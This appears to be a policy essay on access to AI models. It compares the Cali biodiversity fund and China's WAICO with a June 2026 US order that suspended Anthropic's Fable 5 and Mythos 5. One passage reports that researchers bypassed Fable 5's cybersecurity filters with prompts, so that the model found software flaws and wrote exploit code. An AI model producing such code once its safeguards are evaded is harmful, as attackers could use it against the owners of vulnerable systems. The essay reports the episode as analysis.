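Three companies had paid into the fund by 20 October 2026, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). Prozomix, a British firm, gave $5,000, the Belgian company E-BIOM gave $1,085, and TierraViva AI, also British, gave $1,000. Two more companies had pledged a total of $3,571. The fund's designers had mentioned that it might raise a billion dollars a year. At 0.1 per cent of revenue, that would require contributions on a trillion dollars of sales. The drug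 company in the example would alone owe more than a hundred times what the fund had collected.

The same report gives several explanations. Juliette Landry of IDDRI says companies may well ask why they should contribute when their rivals do not. Pakhi Das of the charity Plant-for-the-Planet knows of no country that has passed, or is discussing, a law to encourage contributions. Companies also want safeguards on how the fund spends their money. The drug industry's international federation blames the fund's design, which it says overlaps with existing law and reflects a misunderstanding of how companies use data to discover medicines.

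The federation has an interest in not paying, but its complaint about overlap is fair. The 2024 decision leaves national rules on access and benefit-sharing intact and only invites governments to align them with the fund. India won amendments in the last hours of the Cali talks, and *COP16 adopts initial modalities for DSI multilateral mechanism with last-minute amendments* (Ramakrishnan, 2024) reports that they helped developing countries preserve their sovereign rights over genetic resources. Keeping national rules is a sensible precaution for a country that distrusts the fund, but it means that a company may be charged a second time even if it holds a certificate.

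The bargaining comparison used for the nuclear case, between access inside an agreement and access outside it, gives a simpler explanation. A company gets the same sequence data whether or not it pays, so the fund can offer only a certificate of uncertain legal value and some goodwill in exchange for $800,000.

COP17, held in Yerevan in October 2026, was supposed to fix the thresholds and rates, but basic questions were still open in its last days. In the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11*, the conference's president asked ministers whether companies should pay on total revenue or could choose to count only revenue from products that use the data. If a quarter of the example company's revenue came from such products, the narrower count would cut its payment from $800,000 to $200,000. It would also bring back part of the tracing problem, because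 somebody would have to decide which products count.

The president's draft decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, reaffirmed the indicative rates and left the harder questions to a new working group. The group would report to the next conference, which will be in 2028 according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026). The draft would let the fund issue certificates in the meantime and make early payouts, but only once it holds $150 million. Reaching that sum would take a year's contributions from 188 companies like the one in the example.

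The draft's formula for early payouts would divide 70 per cent of the money for governments according to an index of biodiversity, 20 per cent equally and 10 per cent in favour of poorer countries. The formula does not include the origin of the sequences, although the 2024 decision had listed it as a possible criterion while warning that the records were incomplete. *From global biodiversity commitments to local action*, a 2026 London School of Economics paper, finds that biodiversity, origin and need favour different countries, so the choice of formula determines who benefits. Under the draft, a country whose microbes had led to a profitable drug would get no more than an equally biodiverse and equally poor country whose microbes had not.

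It is early to call the fund a failure. Landry thinks the small sum does not prove it is one, and much depends on whether governments create the right conditions. No government has yet tested a compulsory version. Governments routinely tax companies without controlling their raw materials, so charging for commercial use is workable in principle. But the fund's first twenty months suggest that companies will not pay for something they already have unless a law makes them.

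### Carrying the design over to AI models

The same separation could work for open-weight models. Anyone could still download the weights, while large companies that earn money from open models would pay a small share of their revenue into a fund for recipient states. The fund could buy what a download doesn't provide, such as chips, electricity and training for engineers. At the Cali rate, a company with $5 billion in revenue from running open models for customers would owe $5 million, enough for about 160 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the 2025 price. This would weaken the objection that publication gives everything away, because the publisher's home government could still require payment from companies under its jurisdiction.

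Defining who uses an open model would be at least as hard as defining who uses sequence data, and the Yerevan draft was still inviting views on what "direct and indirect use" means. A cloud company that sells access to a named open model is clearly a user, but it is harder to classify a bank whose software supplier has built a fine-tuned model into its product. Before long, most large companies might be indirect users.

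A bigger difference is who provides and who receives. Biodiverse countries, many of them poor, supplied much of the genetic material and wanted a return from richer users. Companies in the United States and China provide the AI models, and poorer states mostly receive them. If the payments went to whoever supplied the model, users everywhere, including those in poor countries, would be paying some of the world's best-funded laboratories. A fund for recipient states would avoid this, but it would need a different justification because those states would be claiming a share of something they did not supply.

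They have a claim as providers of training data. Developers train models on text, images and recordings from all over the world, much of it free to download, and then sell the results. This resembles the complaint about sequence databases far more closely than the publication of weights does. The claim applies just as much to closed models, so it would not justify a fund that charges only the companies that use open ones.

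Recipient states would also have less bargaining power than biodiverse countries, which still control organisms that nobody has sequenced and can regulate access to them by law. Yet biodiverse countries obtained only a request for voluntary payment. A country that mainly downloads AI models has less to withhold, apart from its market and its data. Providers of genetic data also want more than money. Forest & Finance's *Closing statement on the outcomes of CBD COP17* (2026), which gives the position of the CBD Alliance, a network of civil society groups, demands a real voice for provider countries and Indigenous peoples in how others generate, access and use the data. An AI fund could pay recipient states generously and still leave every decision about the next model to its developer.

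The comparison between genetic sequences and model weights is weakest on safety. Some sequences are dangerous, notably those of pathogens, but turning one into a weapon takes a laboratory and considerable skill. A capable model can supply some of the skill, and a cyberattack needs no laboratory. The Cali Fund's method works on companies with accounts, products and a reputation, but it does nothing about a criminal who downloads the same file. Charging for commercial use can recover some of the money that open release gives up, but it cannot provide the inspections or limits on use that a nuclear-style agreement would seek. It could at most pay for better defences in countries that bear the risk, if the money arrived before an attack.

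## China's open models and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The Cali Fund tries to collect money from companies for a resource they already have for free, whereas Chinese officials present free AI models as a contribution in themselves and ask users for no payment. China set out its principles in 2023 and an action plan in 2025, and in July 2026 it founded an intergovernmental body in Shanghai, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Sceptics suspect that recipients will give something in return, chiefly by adopting Chinese technical standards.

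### From public good to organization

China issued the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 and submitted the text again to a United Nations commission on science and technology two years later (China, 2025). The initiative opens by giving development and security equal weight. It also asks for aid to developing countries, to narrow the gap both in AI and in the capacity to govern it. According to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a briefing from an office that European standards bodies keep in China, two of the initiative's principles laid the groundwork for WAICO: respect for national sovereignty in the use of AI, and the idea that AI should be a global public good.

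China released the action plan at Shanghai's World AI Conference on 26 July 2025, and Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives all thirteen points. One proposes a transnational open-source community in which countries share basic resources to waste less money duplicating work. Another encourages the leading AI countries to help others with infrastructure, joint laboratories, training and shared datasets. The plan does not oblige anyone to do either. It promises a free flow only of "non-sensitive technical resources" and does not specify who decides what is sensitive.

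The plan calls AI an "international public good". Economists define a public good as something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be prevented from using. A published file of weights has both properties. Hosted access lacks the second, because the owner can close an account. The chips that run a downloaded model lack both, since a chip that is busy with one user's request is not free for another's. The term therefore fits China's published models closely but doesn't fit AI as a whole. Economists also expect companies to produce too few public goods because they cannot charge for them, so Chinese companies' continued spending on these models needs an explanation.

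Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the same 2025 conference. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, signed its founding agreement, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026). WAICO is not part of the UN system, but UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he called the organization a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative. He also stressed that open source is an important route to wider access to AI, according to Caixin's *世界人工智能合作组织在上海成立 29个创始成员国签署协定* (2026).

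Eight more countries signed at the end of July. SESEC lists these first 37 members, of which 16 are in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The list includes no EU members, and India and Nigeria are also absent. Cao and Sun's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026) reports that, according to a foreign ministry spokesman, membership had reached 38 by 9 November and China had become the first country to ratify the agreement. The spokesman still described the organization as in preparation. Russia published its acceptance on 18 November, according to Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026).

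### What members have agreed to

WAICO's first priority is capacity-building through policy exchanges, technical cooperation, staff training and joint research, according to the state news agency report *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (Sun and Zhou, 2026). It will also match countries' needs with suppliers, encourage members to build open-source ecosystems together, and support the UN's work on AI. Any state can join. A Council makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out.

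The RCC, a telecoms association of post-Soviet states, describes the organization's functions somewhat differently. Its *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) puts harmonizing technical standards first, followed by making different systems work together and supporting an open-source ecosystem.

Sun and Zhou write that joining WAICO does not affect a country's cooperation with third parties and places no "unnecessary" constraints on its AI development. Neither Sun and Zhou nor SESEC mentions inspections, safety tests or limits on training among WAICO's terms, or any duty on China to supply anything in particular. A state that joins the NPT, by contrast, accepts inspection of all the nuclear material in its peaceful programme.

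In the bargaining formula from the nuclear case, this puts *c*, what a state gives up by joining, close to zero. Suppose the best open model is worth 8 to a state, and WAICO's courses and contacts add 0.5. Joining then gains the state only 0.5, but that is enough reason to join if *c* is lower. A long list of members is therefore weak evidence that they value the organization highly. The low *c* also means that China has obtained hardly any of the safety commitments it might have sought in a negotiated exchange, though nothing suggests that it was seeking them.

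Membership also has very little to do with access to models. On the day of the signing in July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which went on to top a leaderboard for coding web pages, Cheung and Wang report. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July for anyone to download. The eight later states signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Yicai's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026), so they did not need to join WAICO to get the model. Singapore is not on the list of members, yet its national AI programme has built a model on Qwen, an open family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

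Cheung and Wang compare WAICO with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China created about a decade earlier to finance projects in developing countries. A bank keeps its leverage after a country joins because it approves loans one at a time and can pay them out in stages. To have similar leverage, WAICO would need something else to ration, such as computing power, places on training courses or models that Chinese companies keep closed. Cheung and Wang mention promises in Xi Jinping's speech to the conference and in an eight-point plan from China's state planning commission. If those promises bring chips or engineers, China will have leverage.

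### Has release already fulfilled a right to peaceful use?

Cheung and Wang remark that with WAICO "the benefits have already been handed over". This suggests a legal argument that would matter if states negotiated an AI treaty modelled on the NPT. Article IV of the NPT protects a right to peaceful use of nuclear energy and commits parties to exchange technology. China could argue that, by letting its companies publish models, it had met a similar commitment before the AI treaty existed. Recipient states could also refuse inspections, arguing that they need not accept them in exchange for a right they already have.

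Open-weight release fits the first part of Article IV well. The parties hold their right "without discrimination", and a download page offers everyone the same file, whereas the nuclear suppliers made an exception for India. The right is also a freedom to use the technology rather than a claim on any particular supplier, and a state with the weights on its own machines can exercise that freedom without anyone's permission.

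The argument is weaker when applied to the second part, which covers equipment, materials, and scientific and technological information. Weights are neither equipment nor materials, and releasing them does not provide chips or electricity, the nearest AI counterparts of reactors and fuel. Weights are information, but they reveal little about how to make another model. The technical papers that Chinese laboratories often publish with their models arguably fit the treaty's phrase "scientific and technological information" better.

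Article IV also requires parties to the NPT to keep facilitating exchange for as long as they stay in the treaty, whereas a company that publishes one model makes no commitment to release the next. Cheung and Wang note that Alibaba has released most of the Qwen family but kept Qwen 3 Max closed and sells access to it, and that ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Chinese officials have also discussed limits on releasing the strongest models. Since companies publish the weights, China would be claiming credit under a treaty for decisions that firms made largely for their own reasons.

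A larger difficulty is that Article IV is one side of a bargain, and a benefit that arrives before the other side has promised anything can't be given in exchange for the promise. In English contract law, past consideration is no consideration. If a neighbour mows your lawn unasked, your later promise to pay for it doesn't bind you. Treaties don't follow that rule, and a state may sign one out of gratitude or common interest. But a recipient that already has the weights doesn't need to promise anything to get them.

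Open release could therefore count towards an Article IV duty, but only as the part that costs the supplier least once the model exists. A supplier could claim that it had met the whole duty and use that as an excuse not to share chips, which many recipients need more than open models.

### Standards that come with the technology

In a June 2026 article written with Xu Lei, Zhang Huibin, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law in China, argues that countries offered China's open models will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it". Zhang calls this using technology to carry rules, and thinks it more persuasive and sustainable than exporting rules on their own. Cheung and Wang, who write for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank generally critical of Beijing, quote the passage and take it as a frank account of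 the conditions attached to the models. The passage is one scholar's view, however, and not a government document.

The word "naturally" leaves the mechanism vague. Some norms could spread through the model itself. Chinese rules require AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values", and models trained to comply may still avoid political questions after they are downloaded. A recipient can undo this fairly easily. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity published a version of the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. A ministry in Nairobi could do the same if it noticed the problem and had an engineer available.

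Equipment commits a country to a supplier for longer than a model does. Suppose a government buys Huawei chips because Chinese models run well on them, trains its engineers on Huawei's software and writes its purchasing rules around both. Its engineers could switch to another model in an afternoon, but replacing the data centre would take years and a new budget.

WAICO's meetings could also have considerable influence on standards. If harmonizing standards is one of its main functions, as the RCC lists it, members will discuss tests, data formats and certificates in an organization that China founded and hosts. SESEC notes that most members have limited technological capabilities and leaves open whether the result will be genuine pluralism or the de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards. A delegation with two AI specialists would struggle to contest a draft from a Chinese team of fifty.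 The 2025 action plan is more reassuring because it relies on existing bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union and the International Organization for Standardization, where Europeans and Americans also take part.

Common standards help a country if they let its hospital software work with any model, Chinese or not, but harm it if they suit only Chinese products or require suppliers to get a certificate from Shanghai before selling to members. It is too early to tell which kind WAICO will produce. Even harmful standards would give China less control over a country than the owner of a hosted model has, because a state can reject a standard and keep the model.

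### Why Chinese companies publish

China has reasons for supporting open release that have little to do with poorer countries. Cheung and Wang identify a shortage of computing power as the main one. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 per cent of America's computing power, which put it two years behind. Mozilla estimates a lag of only four months, and Liang had some reason to stress a shortage that investors' money could fix. But the gap in spending is clear, since the four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025 and their Chinese counterparts spent under $40 billion. Publishing a model lets developers abroad improve it at their own expense, which makes up for a little of the difference.

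Release also helps China's chipmakers. Much AI software depends on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, so a rival chip can be awkward to use even when it is fast. Once a model's weights are public, Huawei and others can tune their chips to it, which gives anyone who wants to run the model a reason to consider those chips. The chipmakers need this help, since Liang estimates that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia.

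American export controls have less effect on published weights than on chips. In January 2025, the US government issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models. The rule exempted published weights, and the government withdrew it before it took effect. Zhang and Xu see this as an opportunity for Chinese models to spread abroad in a way that American regulators find hard to block.

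The companies also have a commercial motive, which stems partly from customers' distrust. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but changed that policy after DeepSeek released R1. Its director of product strategy, Li Zixuan, said in an interview that an open model brings fame and some paid business through the company's API. Li added that a Chinese firm that stays closed can't enter the American market at all, because "people just don't accept your API". Customers who would not send their data to a Chinese server may still run a Chinese model on their own machines. This gives recipients some leverage, since a supplier they don't trust has to offer them more than a subscription, though the leverage would shrink if the supplier won their trust.

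These motives do not make the models less useful to a clinic in Zambia. Self-interest, while it lasts, may sustain releases more reliably than goodwill. But if China had plenty of good chips, it would need outside developers less, and a company with a profitable API would have more to lose by publishing its weights. Alibaba's staff were already divided in January 2026, according to Chinese press reports cited by Cheung and Wang, with engineers wanting to release the weights in full and managers more concerned with API revenue.

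A senior engineer at Zhipu gave Cheung and Wang another reason why China tolerates open release. The engineer argued that publishing the largest models changes little for China's security because most people lack the computing power to run them on a threatening scale. The same shortage would stop most poor countries from offering such a model to their whole population. If the engineer is right, the largest models are safe to release partly because few people can make full use of them, which fits poorly with describing them as public goods.

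### What recipient states hope to gain

Members' reasons for joining are less clear than China's reasons for inviting them. Xinhua reports that Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership and said WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping global AI, but guests at an opening tend to offer such praise. The RCC, six of whose members were founders, more specifically hopes for balanced rules that serve both technologically advanced countries and those still building their digital capacity. Guterres made a related point in Shanghai, saying that every nation needs a seat at the table.

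These arguments are about having a say, which makes sense because the models are free anyway. SESEC describes WAICO as a counterpart, focused on developing countries, to the Global Partnership on AI, which follows principles drawn up by the OECD, whose members are mostly rich states. A government that had no part in writing those principles may welcome another forum, particularly one that leaves it free to buy American chips or accept European aid. Sun and Zhou list sovereign equality and consultation among WAICO's principles, but other organizations have promised small states both, and how much of a say such a government gets will depend on how the Council works in practice.

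In the China Economic Net interview, Justin Yifu Lin presents open weights as a second chance at industrial catch-up for the Global South. This fits his long-held view as a development economist that a latecomer can grow faster than a pioneer by adopting technology that others have already paid to invent. An open model is an extreme example, since a poor country pays only the cost of a download for a model that was very expensive to train.

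However, a poorer country catches up only if it grows faster than richer ones, which can download the same models. Richer countries also have more chips, engineers and companies ready to use the models, so their productivity may rise faster. South Korea and Taiwan caught up in electronics because their firms went beyond using foreign technology and learned to make components, then whole products, over decades and with a lot of state support. Fine-tuning and hosting open models could start similar learning, but a country that only runs finished models gets a useful tool and little of the industry behind it. AI might also automate some of the routine office work that poorer countries now sell abroad.

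Lin can fairly reply that withholding the weights would be worse. Rich countries would have strong AI either way, because their citizens can afford subscriptions and their companies can train their own models. Commey's model implies that publication adds most for those with the fewest other means of access. Publication can therefore narrow the gap in who has the technology while the gap in what people do with it widens. Lin's own condition for success, local talent that can turn models into applications, concerns the second gap, so WAICO's training programmes could do more than the models themselves to help countries catch up.

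## The June 2026 shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not quickly tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off worldwide, and Fable 5 stayed off for 19 days. Published open-weight models can't be withdrawn from users in this way. China, for example, cannot recall the models its companies have already published, even if its policy changes. Supporters of open release therefore have good reason to cite the episode, since a hospital running a downloaded model on its own machines would have been unaffected. However, the hospital would still depend on outside developers to publish its next model.

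### From launch to restoration

Anthropic released the two models, which are built on the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was meant for the general public and had filters that blocked most cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organizations search their own systems for flaws before attackers find them. Organizations in more than 15 countries had access to Mythos before the order, according to a Reuters story in Arab News, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026).

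The events that led to the shutdown began when Amazon researchers found prompts that bypassed Fable 5's filters. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter barred access by foreign nationals everywhere, including those on Anthropic's staff, unless the department granted a licence. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that it threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

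Anthropic complied, but it disputed the danger. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit code, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from China. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. If the result is right, the order denied paying customers a capability that an attacker could have obtained by downloading Kimi K2.7. This fits Commey's point that withholding a model delays only those who have no substitute.

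Foreign governments tried to regain access to the models. At the G7 summit in Evian, France, on 15 June, several delegations discussed a "trusted partners" scheme with the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. One diplomat told Reuters that the partners could be countries or companies. The summit produced nothing conclusive, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI.

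Lutnick first eased the restrictions on 26 June, letting Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to over 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Fortune (2026), all based in the United States. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June the department lifted its controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 was again limited to selected partners, and Anthropic was still working with the government on which foreign organizations could use it.

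The shutdown matters more as a precedent than for its practical damage, which was probably modest. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, and Anthropic's older models kept running throughout. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports British MP Al Carns's complaint that hospitals had lost access, but they could hardly have come to depend on it so quickly.

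### When using a model counts as an export

American export controls developed around things that leave the country, such as machines, blueprints and software. They also cover "deemed exports", in which someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner and the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. The June order went further and treated access to a hosted model as an export.

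The order took an ordinary form, an "is-informed" letter, which Commerce uses to notify one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* finds that only the breadth of this letter was unprecedented. The letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but it applied equally to people with no connection to those services, such as a schoolteacher in Nairobi.

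*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) identifies two breaks with past practice. Commerce had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. And in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power.

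The government's likely defence is that selling access to a model might amount to handing over the technology, because of distillation, in which someone puts huge numbers of questions to a model and trains another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions this argument, because a programmer can also, with enough effort, reconstruct source code from the version of a program that a computer runs, and the rules on deemed exports expressly exclude that version. By contrast, Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the government's legal authority plausible, though the facts were unclear.

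No court has settled the question. A legal technology company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June but dropped its case once access returned. Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented the company, confirms this in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Commerce could therefore send a similar letter to another provider at any time, and foreign customers might learn of it only when they lost access.

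Giving a foreigner a model's weights probably counts as a release of technology, so American law applies more easily to a transfer of weights than to a chat. Once a company has published the weights, however, they fall under the export rules' exception for widely available software. The White House seems to accept this. Its later framework for advanced models states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

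### What governments did and what others urged

India had more at stake than most poorer countries, since it was Anthropic's second-largest market. S. Krishnan, the most senior civil servant in its IT ministry, raised the shutdown in Washington on 25 June, during a summit of Pax Silica, a US-led group that aims to build AI supply chains without China. In Seth's *US assures India over AI 'kill switch' as 'Pax Silica' expands* (2026), Krishnan said American officials had told him that access would not be cut off once provided, adding, "I think that was an assurance." In ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026), he described a narrower promise, that access would not be an issue for "trusted partners". On 26 June, the first exemption went only to American organizations.

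Gupta's *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (2026) reports that the ministry began testing critical code with other models while it sought access to Mythos. Krishnan described these models as 60 to 70 per cent as capable as Mythos but did not name them, so they may have been open, closed or both. The ministry also encouraged government departments to set aside at least 15 per cent of their IT budgets for cybersecurity. Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* reports that the government started work on a strategy for AI infrastructure under domestic control. Meanwhile, it kept asking for Mythos 5 through Project Glasswing. Gupta describes American export restrictions on Mythos as still in force in July, but Commerce had lifted them by then, and India was waiting to be added to the list of partners.

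Businesspeople wanted bolder measures, and The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* reports several of their proposals. Mohandas Pai, a former finance chief of Infosys, called for a national AI fund of about $5 billion a year. The government's existing programme has a total budget of about $1.25 billion. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, urged India to use smaller and open-source models, including Chinese ones. The investor Hemant Mohapatra doubted that money was the main obstacle and pointed to talent and computing power. The chief executive of Sarvam, an Indian AI developer, warned against confusing access with ownership (Business Today, 2026). Sarvam has a commercial interest in this advice because it publishes its own models.

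Jaspreet Bindra, a co-founder of AI&Beyond, told Gupta that open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and Qwen could run much more cheaply on Indian infrastructure. He also saw a political risk in using Chinese models widely, because Washington might interpret it as a signal about India's loyalties. A country can download open-weight models without the supplier's permission, but a third country can still object.

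None of these proposals was government policy, and Pai's fund had no legislation behind it. Support in India for turning to open weights after the shutdown came mostly from entrepreneurs. The ministry chose to spread its risk while trying to regain access to the American model.

Governments in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia seem to have said little in public. RUSI predicts that restrictions of this kind will make the Global South more reluctant to rely on closed models and more interested in open ones, and it lists regional projects such as Latam-GPT in Latin America, SEA-LION in Southeast Asia and UlizaLlama in Africa. Chile's president announced Latam-GPT in February 2026, four months before the shutdown, so the interest already existed. Some of these governments may have said little because their countries had little to lose. Access to Mythos had reached only a small minority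 of states, and the rest lost a three-day-old model that many of their citizens could not afford.

Officials elsewhere were more vocal. Nolan reports that politicians in France and Finland warned against relying on technology that others could switch off, and that a German member of the European Parliament proposed pooling computing power with middle powers such as Canada and Singapore. In an interview for Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*, Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, asked for trusted partners to help shape such controls rather than have them "imposed". *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with cybersecurity. That would protect Japan if it lost access to Anthropic's models, but another order from Washington could cut off OpenAI's models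 too.

### Hosted access and a downloaded copy compared

For a recipient, the two differ mainly in who can cut off the service, who sees the data, who fixes faults and what happens as the model ages.

At least three outsiders can cut off a hosted model: the developer, its government and the cloud company whose servers it runs on. Nobody can remotely stop a downloaded copy on a ministry's own machines. But many people who use open models don't run them themselves. Gordon reports that in one week of June, the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a popular platform for reaching different models online, all came from Chinese companies. Their users also relied on hosts, but if a model's weights are public, other companies can host it, so a customer who loses one host has to find another but can keep the same model.

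Running a downloaded copy of a model still requires hardware, which suppliers can withhold. A US rule of November 2026 added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Having to share data with the supplier is a problem for finding software flaws, the task that made Mythos attractive. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can study attempts to get round the filters. A ministry that uses a hosted model to look for flaws in its power grid's software must send that software to a foreign company that answers to a foreign government. If the ministry runs its own copy of a model, it can keep the code in the building, but no outside supplier is watching for an employee who uses the same model to plan an attack.

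Hosting is most useful when something goes wrong. Within about two weeks of the order, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and every user got it when Fable 5 returned. But the filter also flags more harmless coding requests than before and passes them to an older model, and customers can't opt out. Someone who has downloaded a model can test a correction before installing it, or refuse it, but they need somebody competent to notice the fault, and the developer may never issue a correction.

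An ageing model is a bigger problem for some users than for others. Providers of hosted models replace them with better ones and eventually retire the old ones, which is inconvenient for a hospital that has spent months validating a diagnostic tool on one version. Gupta notes that companies that change models face new performance tests, retraining and regulatory certification. A downloaded model does not change, so the hospital can use it for as long as it meets its needs. A national cyber-defence team has to keep upgrading, because the attackers it faces will move to newer models.

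### A permanent copy without a permanent supply

The promise that nobody can withdraw an open model is true of each copy but does not extend to its successors. Suppose open models follow closed ones by *L* months. A country that always downloads the newest open model stays *L* months behind. If developers stop publishing, its distance from the frontier after *t* more months is

*L* + *t*.

If *L* is four months, as Mozilla estimates, the country would be 16 months behind after one year and 28 after two. DeepSeek's own estimate of three to six months, which Gordon reports, makes little difference because *t* soon exceeds *L*. The country could fine-tune its old model to slow the decline in some areas, but to catch up it would need another developer's model or a very expensive one of its own.

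Open weights therefore reduce dependence without ending it. Customers of a hosted model need the supplier's consent every day, while those who download weights need a new release only every year or so and can get it from any of several companies. If four laboratories each had a 50 per cent chance of ceasing to publish within two years, and their decisions were independent, the chance that all four would stop would be 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. But their decisions are linked. The strongest open models come mainly from China, and the Chinese government could restrain all its laboratories with a single rule, much as the US government stopped Anthropic with a single letter. Existing copies would keep running after a Chinese rule, however, so recipients would have months or years to adjust.

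A state can rent the better hosted model and keep a downloaded open one in reserve. If the hosted model is worth 10 units a year to a ministry and the open one is worth 8, a ministry with no fallback loses about 0.5 units in a 19-day cut-off (10 × 19/365), while one that can switch at once loses about 0.1 (2 × 19/365). With one such cut-off every year, a reserve is worth keeping if it costs less than about 0.4 units a year.

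This sum probably understates the value of a reserve, because losing a system without warning during a cyberattack does more harm than losing it on an average day. The reserve also has to be set up in advance. A ministry that waits for the cut-off can still download the model, but it may need weeks to install and test it, and by then a shutdown like the one in June would be over.

### Why a supplier might want the power to withdraw

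Critics of open release can draw the opposite lesson from the June shutdown, that suppliers should keep the power to withdraw a model. A supplier that offers technology in return for safety commitments needs some remedy if the recipient breaks them. Canada had none after India's nuclear test, because it could not take back the CIRUS reactor. A model's host can end access in an evening, and can also do so when the model itself is faulty. If the Amazon technique had been as dangerous as the government feared, three weeks without Fable 5 would have been a minor loss by comparison, and nobody could have withdrawn an open-weight version.

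The threat also led Anthropic to make commitments before Commerce lifted the controls. According to DW, the company agreed, among other things, to detect and deal with security problems proactively. It also promised to give government testers expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, to tell them promptly about serious jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards), and to provide computing power for government research. Commerce can still withdraw access when it sees fit, as Axios notes, so Anthropic has a continuing reason to keep these commitments.

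These commitments came from an American company, however. No foreign state had broken a condition of access or been offered access on conditions. Foreign users had no part in the dispute that cut off their access or in the negotiations that restored it. The threat of losing access encourages good behaviour only if recipients expect that behaving well will let them keep it, and a cut-off unrelated to their conduct weakens that expectation.

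In the example used with the bargaining formula from the nuclear case, a state with a fairly good open model to fall back on would join only if it was more than 75 per cent confident that the supplier would deliver. If an episode like this one lowered its confidence from 80 to 60 per cent, it would decline. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab similarly told Nolan that unilateral control might add to American leverage in the short term but encourage allies to reduce their dependence later.

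Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that the order may have reflected a legitimate security concern or a disproportionate response to one, but was not a deliberate "kill switch" against allies. That seems right, because the order also affected American customers. It is only partly reassuring, because a state can lose access even when nobody intends to cut it off, and good relations with Washington would not have helped.

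### Guarantees against arbitrary withdrawal

A supplier could keep the power to withdraw access but accept limits on that power. The simplest limit is a contract, which might promise compensation or continued service from an older model. RUSI reports that Microsoft has gone further and promised European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend their services. But a contract cannot exempt a company from its own country's law. Anthropic said publicly that it thought the June order was wrong, but complied immediately.

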